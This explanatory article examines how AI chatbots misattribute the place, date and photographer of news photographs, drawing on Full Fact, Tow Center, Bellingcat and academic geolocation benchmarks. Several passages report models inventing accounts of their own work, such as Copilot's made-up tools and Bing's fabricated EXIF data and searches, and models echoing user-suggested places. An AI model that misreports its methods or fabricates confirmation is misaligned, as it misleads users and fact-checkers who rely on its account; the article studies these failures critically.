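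Companies also rely on users to report mistakes. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in 2025, Grok and Google Lens AI overviews described fake imagery as footage of the attack. In Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack*, Google responded that users could give feedback on errors, for example by clicking a thumbs-down icon, but users can only do this if they already know the answer is false.

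### Full Fact's trial

All of these cases came to light because somebody noticed a bad answer. In February 2026, Full Fact began a more systematic test, asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about the claims and pictures it was checking, before and after each fact-check appeared. Neutral wording matters because a question such as "Is this fire in Tel Aviv?" suggests a wrong answer that the model may accept.

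In five months the charity found 39 major errors, not all of them invented locations. Some were about where a picture came from, as with ChatGPT's answer about the Glasgow fire, and others were about whether a picture was real. The trial also covered false claims on subjects such as quarrels in the royal family.

The 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate without the number of questions Full Fact asked. If it had asked 100 questions, the rate would be 39%, but if it had asked 4,000, the rate would be about 1%. For the same reason, the total can't be used to rank the chatbots.

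Models gave false answers both before and after Full Fact published its fact-checks. The earlier errors could reflect only missing information, since a chatbot may have had no reliable page to find. After publication, the correct answer was online, so the chatbot either didn't search for it, searched and missed it, or found the page and answered differently. Grok, by contrast, quickly used the community note, which sat directly under the post in question.

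OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Among their objections was that Full Fact had used the models through an API, the interface software uses to send them requests, instead of the apps most people use. An app may add web search or other instructions, so the same model could do better there. This is a fair reason not to treat the results as a measure of what app users see.

Another objection was that Full Fact had supplied links to pictures and videos instead of the files themselves. If a model could not open a link, it never processed the picture, so its error is weak evidence of how well it recognises places. But an answer like ChatGPT's about Glasgow would then be a worse fabrication, because the model would have had even less basis for naming the street in the video and could have replied that the link did not open.

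The companies also complained that some of the models were old, so the trial is limited evidence about the newest versions available when Full Fact published its results in August 2026. This objection does not apply to the public cases from the spring, in which users got the wrong answers directly from Grok on X.

### Which errors enter the record

Fact-checkers rarely write about a chatbot that correctly locates a photograph, so even a long list of failures is compatible with a low error rate. The pictures are also unusual because fact-checkers choose viral posts with disputed captions, often from wars, where false claims are common and reliable reports arrive late. This choice may partly explain the apparent link between breaking news and invented origins.

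The record also covers some chatbots more than others. Grok answers publicly on X, where anyone can quote it, and DFRLab could calculate a percentage only because it could collect those replies. Most conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini are private. Grok's six rows in the table above are therefore poor evidence that it invents more origins than its competitors. Full Fact found false answers from Google's and OpenAI's products too when it questioned them itself.

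Reports of public cases usually name the product, such as Grok, but not the version that answered. Companies replace models every few months, so it is hard to tell whether a failure from 2025 would recur in 2026. No one can rerun the original exchange under the same conditions either, because the web now contains articles about the error. A fairer comparison needs pictures of known origin, the same questions for every chatbot, and a record of correct answers as well as errors, as in the Tow Center's test of ten press photographs described by Columbia Journalism Review.

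## Newsroom tests on photographs whose origin was known

### The Tow Center's ten press photographs

In August 2025 the Tow Center gave chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked them to confirm whether each was real and identify its place, date and source. The investigators, named in NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) as Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, chose the kinds of news events that often attract misinformation, and pictures whose origin a fact-checker could find online fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

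The seven chatbots include two ChatGPT models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5, because OpenAI released GPT-5 after the first round and the team reran the test with it. The other five were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Seven chatbots and ten pictures make 70 pairs, so the 280 queries work out at four per pair. These were probably four versions of the same query. They can't have been separate questions about place, date and so on, because a single answer had to contain all the details to count as correct. Columbia Journalism Review mentions that the chatbots received either a downloaded file or a screenshot, and that a "Deep Research" mode was either on or off. Combining these options would give four versions.

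Only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did much better than the other six models, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. If it answered 40 queries, it got about 11 right, and the other six together got about three right out of 240, or roughly 1%.

However, these figures come from only ten pictures. A chatbot that misreads a photograph in one version of the query will probably misread it in the others, so four answers about one picture provide much less evidence than one answer about each of four pictures. With ten different pictures, GPT-5's result could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower.

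The test was also strict, so an answer could fail without inventing anything. The 266 failures include replies that declined to answer and replies that gave the right place but the wrong date and photographer, as with the picture of Pope Leo. So fewer than 95% of the answers contained a fabrication, but the count of fully correct answers doesn't show how many fewer.

Across the experiment, the chatbots got the place right more often than the date, and the date more often than the photographer. The theory that models make more errors on facts without a pattern predicts this order, but the result only weakly supports the theory because the three answers depend on one another. A chatbot that assigns a picture to the wrong flood will then look up that flood's date and the photographers who covered it, which the Tow Center team often saw happen. If a chatbot names the right place half the time,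 the right date in half of those cases, and the right photographer in half of what remains, its success rates are 50%, 25% and 12.5%, even though no step was harder than another. A better test would count how many of the answers with the right place and date also named the right photographer.

### How the answers went wrong

Alberto Saiz photographed the Valencia floods for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search used a number plate, the buildings and the muddy water as clues to find his name. A reverse image search would have led directly to articles that credit him for the same photograph. Perplexity's longer method failed on the other nine pictures.

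Grok's Deep Research mode identified many of the same clues in the same picture but gave a different answer. Someone in the photograph wears a T-shirt that reads "Venice Beach", and Grok treated the text as a clue to the location. It narrowed the options to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, then answered that the picture showed a flood in Venice, Italy, because the other clues suggested Europe.

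The shirt refers to a beach in California, so even a literal reading doesn't point to Italy. People also wear such shirts all over the world, and a fact-checker would have ignored the shirt. Yet the answer fits every clue Grok had listed, since Venice is in southern Europe and does flood. A reader who checks only whether the clues fit the answer would find nothing wrong.

The mistake o4-mini-high made in placing a kitchen in Kharkiv is harder to catch. Sergey Ponomarev took the photograph in Azgour, Morocco, for the New York Times, but the model confused it with a real agency picture by Andrew Marienko. Someone who looked up that picture would find a wrecked kitchen and a genuine credit, and would have to compare the two photographs to see that the kitchens are different. Checking that a cited source exists exposes many invented references, but it wouldn't expose this mistake.

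Text in a picture can also be the best clue available. One of the ten photographs shows police firing at protesters in central Los Angeles on 14 June 2025. Most of the chatbots could read the out-of-focus signs in it, which helped them find the exact location. Grok placed the Valencia flood in the wrong country because it relied on text that did not indicate where the photograph was taken.

Copilot's report on the Myanmar photograph named John Smith as the photographer and Moscow as the place, an error that didn't come from misreading a clue. Besides citing metadata, image searches and copyright records, Copilot claimed to have used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder tool, modelled the position of the sun and looked for watermarks. It concluded that this "multi-method analysis" confirmed both the photographer and the place.

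The report is persuasive mainly because its six methods supposedly agree. An editor might doubt a single tool, but if six independent methods really had pointed to the same man, the case for him would be very strong. However, anyone can repeat a reverse image search in a few seconds and see that the result is different. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Copilot produced more than one such report, with made-up tools, coordinates and sources. Other models also misdescribed their own steps several times, but the investigators could not say how often this happens in general.

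All ten photographs were genuine, but every model called at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. The models often gave as their reason that no news outlet had published the picture, as GPT-5 did with the photograph from Gaza. Outlets had published all ten widely, so the searches had failed to find them. Sometimes a model called the downloaded file AI-generated and a screenshot of the same picture real, or the other way round. Both showed the same scene, so the different answers must have come from the file or from chance.

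### Hedged answers and Deep Research modes

In the Tow Center's test, an answer's tone was not a reliable sign of whether it was correct. The models gave some wrong answers with complete certainty and hedged some correct ones, including many of the correct verdicts that a photograph was real, with words such as "likely" or "appears to be".

Examples like these don't by themselves show poor calibration. Calibration depends on how often hedged answers are correct and how often certain ones are, and ten photographs are too few to estimate either rate well.

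In Deep Research mode, or a similar mode called Extended Thinking, a chatbot spends much longer on searches and intermediate steps before it answers. With such a mode on, chatbots declined or expressed uncertainty less often and gave more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives 40 queries, declines 10, answers 4 correctly and gets 26 wrong. With the longer search, it declines only 2 but still answers just 4 correctly, so it gets 34 wrong. The user has waited longer and received eight more false answers, each probably with a longer list of supporting steps.

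The Venice and Kharkiv answers both came from Deep Research modes. Two examples can't establish a cause, but they fit the investigators' observation that later steps often build on an early wrong conclusion. When that happens, additional steps make the first mistake look better supported.

Mike Caulfield, who studies online information, told Columbia Journalism Review that a chatbot's reasoning is "very often just a first draft", useful for offering a place or a clue that someone can verify. It makes sense to use the Valencia answers this way, because both chatbots pointed out the number plate, and a person who looked up its format could have rejected Venice. But Caulfield also warned that people without expertise can't tell when a chatbot is doing well and when it is making things up.

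The photograph test didn't separately measure how often a chatbot invents the article in which a picture first appeared. The nearest measure is a March 2025 Tow Center test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, which used quoted text and no images. The team took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight chatbots to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The team used only excerpts that returned the original article among the first three results when pasted into Google, so an ordinary search could find every article.

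Finding where a photograph was first published is probably harder than finding the article a quoted sentence came from. An exact sentence usually appears in only one article and its copies, whereas a description of a flooded street fits thousands of pictures. If chatbots cite the wrong article even when they have its exact words, readers have little reason to trust the articles they cite for photographs. But this is an inference from text, and it gives no error rate for images.

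### Bellingcat's tests on unpublished photographs

Bellingcat tests only whether chatbots can identify where a photograph was taken. Since 2025 it has used its own unpublished pictures, so a chatbot has to work from clues in the image and can't rely on a copy online or a caption in its training data.

| Test | Systems | Pictures | Task | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bing AI and Bard | A few from Edmonton and Ottawa | Give coordinates, with the city and date supplied | Neither succeeded unaided |
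| June 2025 | 20 models, with Google Lens for comparison | 25 | Name the place | ChatGPT o4-mini-high |
| August 2025 | 24 models | 20 of the same 25 | Name the place | Google AI Mode |
| October 2026 | Models from six developers and two specialised systems | 52 | Give one set of coordinates | Claude Opus and Fable, Gemini 4 Argon |

Bellingcat's 2023 test, *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, is too old to show how skilled current chatbots are, but it records invented checks in unusual detail. Dennis Kovtun removed the EXIF data from photographs and gave them to Microsoft's Bing AI, later renamed Copilot, and Google's Bard. He told Bing that a picture of a street corner in Ottawa had no usable EXIF data, but Bing still listed a camera model, exposure settings and the time the picture was taken, and added that the flash had been off.

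Bing then claimed to have run a reverse image search and linked to a Flickr album. The link led to an error page, and the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had no copy. Bing also described clicking on a point in Google Maps. The coordinates it reported from the album and the map matched to four decimal places, or about ten metres. Two real checks would hardly ever agree so closely, since one supposedly used a stranger's photograph and the other a click on a road. The match suggests that Bing guessed the coordinates once and made up both accounts of where they came from.

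Bing's coordinates were only about 200 metres off, which is less impressive given that Kovtun had supplied the city and Bing had chosen a spot near its best-known landmark. To support the choice, Bing cited a sign for Parliament Hill and a Canadian flag, neither of which was in the picture.

Bing twice gave the High Level Bridge as the location of Edmonton pictures that show no bridge. When Kovtun objected to the second answer, Bing changed it to City Hall and mentioned a pyramid-shaped glass roof. The picture shows no such roof, although City Hall stands about 80 metres away, out of view. Bing may have taken the detail from the conversation, since Kovtun had mentioned a pyramid-shaped roof while asking about the previous picture.

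Bard was more cautious and declined to locate the first photograph, but it too claimed to have tried a reverse image search. For the second, it named a park and an "Edmonton Space and Science Centre" that does not exist, and linked to a real centre in Vancouver. It reached the right part of Ottawa only after several hints. Kovtun could tell the answer was roughly right because he already knew the area, but a user with an unknown picture would not have that knowledge.

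Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the models had "improved dramatically" by April 2025. The June 2025 test gave each of 20 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI 25 holiday photographs, from city streets to open countryside, without context or EXIF data. It compared their 500 answers with those of Google Lens. Three ChatGPT models (o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) did better than Google Lens, though not by much according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), and the rest did worse.

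DCOD's *Les LLMs surpassent-ils Google Lens en géolocalisation visuelle ?* (2025) includes several successes by ChatGPT. It placed a snowy road in Japan in the Nagano and Toyama area, based on Japanese characters and the safety barriers. In a photograph of an alley in Singapore, it read an address from a label. Gemini misread the script in the same picture and placed the alley in Thailand.

Grok placed a Swiss field in the Netherlands after the user's name influenced its answer. A user's name, like the words on a T-shirt, is very weak evidence of where a photograph comes from, but a reader can at least see the T-shirt in the picture. The influence of a user profile is invisible unless the chatbot mentions it, and it could lead to two people getting different answers about the same image.

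Every model in the June test gave at least one completely wrong answer. Bellingcat said ChatGPT was typically more confident than Gemini, which often led to better answers but also to more hallucinations. Both can happen if one model answers more often. Suppose it tries 20 of the 25 pictures and gets 12 right, while a more cautious model tries 10 and gets 8 right. The first model gives four more correct answers than the cautious one, but also six more wrong ones.

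The scoring favoured confident models. Bellingcat rated answers from 0 for no attempt to 10 for an accurate and specific location, so a wrong answer couldn't score below a refusal. This suits an investigator who wants leads and will check each one, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which chatbot invents the fewest places. It put the Claude models at the greatest disadvantage. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 sometimes named only a continent, and DCOD reports that Sonnet frequently refused to answer in its extended thinking mode.

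That last result conflicts with the Tow Center's finding that longer modes answer more often. DCOD also reports real gains from the longer search only for o4-mini-high and Grok. So the effect seems to depend on the chatbot and the task, and a "Deep Research" label doesn't predict whether a chatbot will answer more often, more cautiously or more accurately.

### Why GPT-5 did better in one test and worse in the other

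For the August 2025 retest, Bellingcat dropped five photographs published in its June article and ran 24 models on the other 20. The new models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Google's AI Mode, which ranked first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in Thinking mode. For a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers in the background, GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country, although o4-mini-high had named the right street. Bellingcat also tried GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, on five of the hardest pictures and found it no more accurate than o4-mini-high.

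The results for the Noordwijk beach photo show the same decline. Most older models had at least recognised the Netherlands, but GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France. AI Mode was the first model to name Noordwijk. GIJN reports that AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro with Deep Research. The same family of models therefore gave different results in different products.

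Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* described the Tow Center's findings as in line with Bellingcat's. Both tests found that chatbots fail often, but their results for GPT-5 differed. GPT-5 Thinking was the best of the seven models the Tow Center tested, but it disappointed Bellingcat in the same month.

The choice of pictures probably explains most of this. GPT-5 sometimes found pages containing the exact image, which helps a lot with a widely published agency photograph but not at all with somebody's holiday snapshot. A model can get better at finding published pictures while getting worse at interpreting visual clues. If this explanation is right, neither test predicts how GPT-5 would have handled a bystander's video that had been online for an hour, with a few copies and a false caption.

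Chance may have contributed too. With 20 pictures, a single answer that scores 10 instead of 0 moves a model's average by half a point on the ten-point scale. Grok 4's average was only marginally higher than Grok 3's, and some of its answers were better and others worse, so that difference means little. The drop from o4-mini-high to GPT-5 is more credible because it appeared in several versions of GPT-5. OpenAI had meanwhile removed the option to select o4-mini-high, so users could not go back to it.

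### Retests in late 2026

In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho ran a harder test with 52 unpublished photographs that required a single set of coordinates for each. They tested current Claude, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi models, along with GeoSeer, a commercial service, and GeoCLIP, an older type of system that doesn't generate text. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best.

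They scored the answers in two ways. The GeoGuessr formula gives an answer 500 metres from the true spot only about 15 points more, out of 5,000, than one 5 km away. For an investigator, that difference in distance can separate the right building from the wrong side of town. They therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, in which every tenfold reduction in error counts the same, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 metres.

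Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 pictures within 1 km. The best models placed more than half within 25 km, but each could still have missed by more than that on as many as 25 pictures. Postma and Ramalho call the improvement marked, and it probably is, but the scores don't measure its size because the pictures, the task and the scoring all changed after 2025.

Refusals were rare. GeoSeer declined four pictures as unsuitable, and Mistral Large 4 declined one because it showed too little. Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one picture, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly ran out of time on another. The Claude models of June 2025 sometimes named only a continent, but their prompt allowed answers like "somewhere in Europe", while this one asked for a single set of coordinates. The high response rate may therefore be due more to the prompt than to any change in the models' caution. Because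 the prompt asked for a single point, a wrong one is an ordinary error unless the model presented it as established.

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) describes a smaller test by the fact-checking desk of 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), a Chinese news outlet. In November 2026 the desk gave four chatbots and two geolocation tools ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. The median error was 0.39 km for the free version of ChatGPT (running GPT-6), 259 km for the free version of Gemini (running Gemini 3), and 420 km for DeepSeek.

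ChatGPT nevertheless scored fewer total points than GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. It placed six of the ten pictures within 1 km and a seventh within 25 km, but missed the other three by more than 25 km. Those three misses lowered its total, but how large they were made no difference to its median error of 0.39 km, which lies between the fifth and sixth smallest errors. Someone with a single photograph can't know whether ChatGPT has placed it closely or missed by a long way, so the median is a poor guide to how far they can trust one answer.

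The fact-checkers also could not predict the failures well. They had rated a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles as the easiest picture because it shows a landmark and a legible bus stop sign, but Gemini placed it in Japan. The systems did best on a Spanish scene of medium difficulty, which all six placed within 1 km of the correct location. The desk ran each picture only once and warns that chance may have affected the results, but the Los Angeles error shows that a system can misplace a picture even when it contains an obvious clue.

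Like the Tow Center a year earlier, the fact-checkers saw a risk that if the first candidate is wrong, further searching will easily turn up material that supports it. For a seaside picture from Chile, ChatGPT cited a 2023 government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade, a green area and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. The decree shows that the bay has features like those in the picture, but many other seafronts have them too, so it doesn't show that the picture was taken there.

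Several models also generated accounts afterwards of using map tools that they may not have been able to operate. 澎湃新闻 reports that ChatGPT's answers included an admission that it had not really used the three-dimensional terrain matching in Google Earth. The admission is more plausible than the original claim, but it too is just text that the model generated when someone asked about its method.

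## Benchmark experiments on wrong places and suggested places

Newsroom tests use ten to about fifty pictures, which is enough to show how chatbots fail but not how often the worst failures happen. Academic benchmarks use hundreds or thousands. Their designers can also change one thing, such as a shop sign or a sentence in the question, and measure how much the answer changes.

### How benchmarks score a place

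Most benchmarks measure the great-circle distance between the predicted and the true coordinates, which is the shortest route over the Earth's surface. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, compute it with the haversine formula:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. If a model gives a place name instead of coordinates, the scorers usually use the coordinates of that place's centre.

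Benchmarks then convert these distances into scores. Many report the share of answers within 25, 200 and 750 km of the true location, and label these thresholds "city", "region" and "country". Others use a smooth curve, like the GeoGuessr formula. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer 100·exp(−0.005d) points, where d is the distance in km, so the score falls to half at about 138 km. The table applies four of these rules to four errors.

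| Error | Within 1 km? | Within 25 km? | GeoGuessr points (of 5,000) | SIGNPOST-Bench points (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m (the building next door) | Yes | Yes | 5,000 | 99.96 |
| 17 km (Scheveningen instead of Noordwijk) | No | Yes | 4,943 | 91.9 |
| 500 km | No | No | 3,576 | 8.2 |
| 5,000 km | No | No | 175 | 0.0 |

None of the four rules noticeably penalises a model for naming the building next door. Scheveningen even counts as the right "city" for the Noordwijk hotel, because the two resorts are less than 25 km apart. A model can therefore score high accuracy while inventing many names, and nobody can tell how many from the distances alone.

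Measuring distance does have an advantage over matching names. As Zhang and Wang point out, a test that looks for the name of a New York neighbourhood would mark "Lower Manhattan" and "Chicago" as equally wrong, although one is about 1 km off and the other 1,200 km. But converting names into coordinates introduces other errors. The centre of Paris lies 0.76 km from one of their test sites, so every answer no more precise than "Paris" counted as correct to within 1 km, which raised the site's success rate by 20.7 points. In another case, the lookup could not verify an answer, so it used the best-known place in the world with that name and recorded an error of 16,609 km. Together, four faults of this kind had reversed the direction of their main result, and Zhang and Wang found the faults only by reading individual answers.

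For its set of 6,152 street scenes, *From Pixels to Places* removed images without signs or other clear clues. That is reasonable for a test of skill, but it leaves out the pictures with the fewest clues, where a model's specific answer is most likely to be invented.

### How large the errors are

Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested 16 models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. o1, one of OpenAI's strongest models in February 2025, had the lowest mean error, 681 km, but its median error was only 183 km.

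o1's median error was 183 km, but its mean error was 681 km. Jay and colleagues attribute the gap to outliers where the model was completely wrong. Making the worst errors larger raises the mean but not the median. For example, if nine answers are each 180 km off and a tenth is 5,000 km off, the median is 180 km and the mean is 662 km. Since half of o1's errors were 183 km or less, the other half must have averaged at least 1,178 km.

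Median and mean error can rank models differently. GPT-4o had a lower median error than Gemini 1.5 Pro (216 km against 287 km) but a higher mean (877 km against 783 km). GPT-4o was therefore more accurate on a typical picture, while Gemini's largest errors raised its mean less. Both models are long out of date, but a benchmark that reports only medians would still miss this kind of difference.

Large errors remain common. The *SIGNPOST-Bench* preprint of August 2026 tests 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 5,111 photographs that contain readable text. On the unedited photographs, the median error was 282 km, and 11.7% of the answers were more than 2,500 km off. The prompt told the models not to refuse and to give their best estimate even if uncertain, so these misses are ordinary errors rather than fabrications.

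In February 2026, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues presented the results of *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, which used 100 private photographs that had never been online. With a prompt that allowed only a place name as output, Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place for 66% of the pictures, came within 50 km for 78%, and got the country right for 93%. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the collection is small and most of the pictures are from Europe.

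One of its failures, on a picture of the harbour of Marzamemi in Sicily, shows how specific a wrong answer can be. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Al Fanar promontory in Tyre, Lebanon, because of a flat-roofed building with arches, palm trees and warm evening light. With a prompt that alternated observations and inferences, it mistook a red building on an islet for a Greek chapel and chose a particular beach near a resort hotel in Crete. Palm trees, arches and evening light occur all around the Mediterranean, so they would support "a Mediterranean harbour" but neither of those specific places.

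Di Gisi and colleagues credit the second prompt with a success in Copenhagen, where they say the model checked its clues against maps and Street View. The published prompt offers no such tools, so the model may have invented that check.

A model's choice of the wrong country is easier to understand if the picture closely resembles others taken in that country. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, a 2026 workshop paper, looked for such resemblance in the wrong answers of nine small open models. For each wrong answer, the researchers found the five most similar pictures in the collection and checked whether any came from the country the model had named. For Qwen3-VL-4B, at least one did for 44% of wrong answers in one collection, but only 17% and 8% in two others.

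These percentages probably understate how many errors come from confusing places that look alike. A similar picture from the true country can never match a wrong answer, so a collection with many pictures of the same places gives a low percentage for any model. Still, one example looks more like a general preference for certain countries than a confusion. Given one picture from Pakistan and one from India, Qwen3-VL-4B produced the same ranking for both: India, Pakistan, the United States, Australia, Canada. It is hard to see what in a South Asian scene would put Canada fifth, but a prior that favours countries with many photographs online easily could.

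### Landmarks and signs that suggest the wrong place

The masking test by Zhou and colleagues measures how strongly a landmark influences a model's answer. Strong influence does no harm if the landmark is the real Eiffel Tower, so they add a second measure that also tracks the true place.

Suppose a model sees the Las Vegas street with its replica tower masked and gives Las Vegas a probability of 40% and Paris 10%. With the tower visible, it gives Las Vegas 10% and Paris 80%. The odds move from 4 to 1 in favour of Las Vegas to 8 to 1 in favour of Paris, a factor of 32. The harm score is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 3.5.

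They computed both measures with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and kept 3,000 photographs that scored high on both. GPT-4o placed 30.5% of these within 25 km of the true location, GPT-4o-mini 19.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 16.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reached 27.9% on a standard benchmark. HoloGeo, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the team trained to weigh several clues, reached 27.3% on the landmark photographs.

Low scores are expected because the team chose pictures on which a landmark had already misled a model. The results show what happens when a landmark is misleading, but they don't measure how often that occurs. The models tested are also much older than the July 2026 preprint.

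Written words can mislead in the same way, as the "Venice Beach" T-shirt misled Grok. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used an image editor to make four altered copies of each *SIGNPOST-Bench* photograph. One copy removes the selected text, and the other three replace it with plausible local text, unrelated text or the name of a place on another continent. The edits are meant to leave architecture, roads and vegetation unchanged, so the rest of the image should still give a model evidence against the false name.

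The false names raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km, and the share of answers with errors above 2,500 km rose from 11.7% to 31.7%. But most answers were not near the place on the sign. Among the 1,732 photographs whose false name the team could map, the share of answers within 50 km of that place ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5 at 11.6%. In some models, fewer than half of the answers moved towards the false place, and a minority of very large jumps accounted for much of the average shift.

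Compared with the copies without text, false place names increased the mean error by 1,577 km and unrelated text increased it by 959 km, while plausible local text reduced it by 379 km. The unrelated text was not a neutral control, because the instructions for generating it asked for a different language or script. Thai lettering on a street in Brazil, for example, names no city but still suggests a region. Some of the added error therefore probably came from the script rather than from any place name.

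A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs can be easier to mislead with signs showing false place names. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored higher than the 30-billion one on the original photographs (42.8 points against 38.9) but lower on those with false place names (25.5 against 29.0).

Real scenes can pose the same problem as these edited ones. One of the benchmark's examples is a street in Holland, Michigan, where the signs can suggest the Netherlands while everything else points to North America.

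### When the user suggests a place

A suggestion can also come from outside the picture. Jay and colleagues let GPT-4o guess the location of 319 Street View images, then gave it the top ten Google Lens results for each and asked it to guess again. Its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km. They blame irrelevant results, which makes sense because a frame cut from Street View is unlikely to have copies online, and the search would mostly find lookalikes. (They also report that accuracy on countries fell from 80% to 4%. That is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km and may partly be a scoring problem.)

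More often, the suggestion comes from the user. Zhang and Wang study this in GeoHint, the first of two tasks in their September 2026 preprint. (In the second, the model checks a claimed location.) GeoHint uses street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and adds a true but coarse hint to the question: "I took this photo near X." X is a real place 0.5 to 6 km from the site. The picture stays the same while X changes, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the hint. The prompt requires the model to name a neighbourhood and a building.

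The five models were Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion and 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang define the echo rate as the share of answers that give X itself as the area or building. The rate was 12.2% for Gemini, 19.2% for Opus, 22.8% for Haiku, 24.6% for the larger Qwen model and 42.3% for the smaller one.

When a model repeats a place name from the user's prompt, its answer can mislead even if the user's sentence was true. Someone who mentions a nearby museum and gets its name back may take this as confirmation that the picture shows the museum, but the answer adds no evidence because the name came from the user. The same thing happens when a chatbot repeats a viral caption, except that in the museum example nobody intended to deceive.

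The echo rate hardly depended on how useful the hint was. It was 27.4% for the nearest hints, 22.1% for the middle band and 24.6% for the farthest. This is not surprising, because a model often can't tell how far away the suggested place is. It could judge from the name whether people commonly use the place to say where they are, but that made almost no difference either. The models repeated the most commonly used reference points 24.4% of the time and the least used ones 22.9%.

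How much the picture showed did matter. Zhang and Wang call a site legible if at least half of the answers given without a hint were within 1 km and more specific than city level. By this definition, 44 sites were legible and the other 65 were illegible. They then divided each answer's error by the distance from the site to the hinted place. If the hinted place is 2 km away and the model names it, the error is also 2 km and the ratio is 1. If the model instead locates the site correctly, the ratio is close to 0.

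| Distance to the hint | Illegible sites: median ratio | Illegible sites: typical error | Legible sites: median ratio | Legible sites: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 1.27 km | 0.69 | 0.54 km |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 2.17 km | 0.44 | 0.75 km |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 3.04 km | 0.24 | 0.99 km |

(The typical errors are geometric means, which very large errors affect less than they affect an ordinary mean.)

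Zhang and Wang conclude from the two values of 1.00 that the model repeats the hint when the picture shows little. The median supports a slightly weaker claim, because only 29.6% of the answers at illegible sites repeated the hint. If about 30% of the answers have a ratio of exactly 1 and the rest divide evenly above and below it, the median is 1.00 even though most answers name somewhere else. Still, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hint was, so the model added nothing to the user's own knowledge.

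At legible sites the picture clearly helped. The ratio fell from 0.69 to 0.24 only because the distance to the hint grew faster than the error. The typical error still nearly doubled over the same range, so the lower ratio does not mean that distant hints were harmless.

Some of the error in the band with the farthest hints is due to the wording of the hint rather than poor judgement by the model. Few people in a dense city would say "near" about a place 5 km away, so it is sensible for a model to take the word to mean about a kilometre.

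It is harder to measure whether a true hint makes a model less accurate than no hint at all. Zhang and Wang used the answers given without a hint to decide which sites were legible, with a median of only five answers per site. Some sites passed because those few answers happened to be good, which made the accuracy without a hint look too high. This bias affects the initial comparison, in which three of the five models seemed to do worse at legible sites with a near hint than without one.

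To correct for this, they randomly split the answers given without a hint for each site into two halves, using one to classify the site and the other to measure accuracy, and repeated this 200 times. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash then did clearly worse with a near hint, losing 8.4 percentage points (standard deviation 4.4 across the splits). Claude Opus 5 and the larger Qwen model showed no clear change. The smaller Qwen model gained 10.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 20.2. Part of these gains may come from the scoring, which counts a model as correct if it just repeats a hint 0.8 km from the site.

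However, the correction covers only the nearest hints. With hints 3 to 6 km away, the uncorrected accuracy of all five models at legible sites was 15 to 28 points lower than without a hint. The correction shifted results in the nearest band by 3 to 12 points, so it would probably not eliminate these drops. A user's rough hint may therefore do little harm on a clear picture if it is fairly close, but a hint that is several kilometres off probably makes most of these models less accurate.

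### Tests of sources and photographers

None of these methods can score a photographer's name, because a name has no coordinates. Few benchmarks have tried another way to score it. The Tow Center's test, which collected 280 answers about ten pictures, is still the most direct test of how models credit press photographs. Several research datasets are more relevant to this question than geolocation benchmarks are, but each leaves out an important part of it.

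*"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet and colleagues, 2024) introduced 5Pils, a dataset of 1,676 images that professional fact-checkers had examined. The labels for each image's original context come from the fact-checkers' articles. According to *COVE* (2025), which builds a further dataset on 5Pils, it was the first collection of real misinformation to carry such labels. It is therefore much better suited to studying invented provenance than a set of holiday photos.

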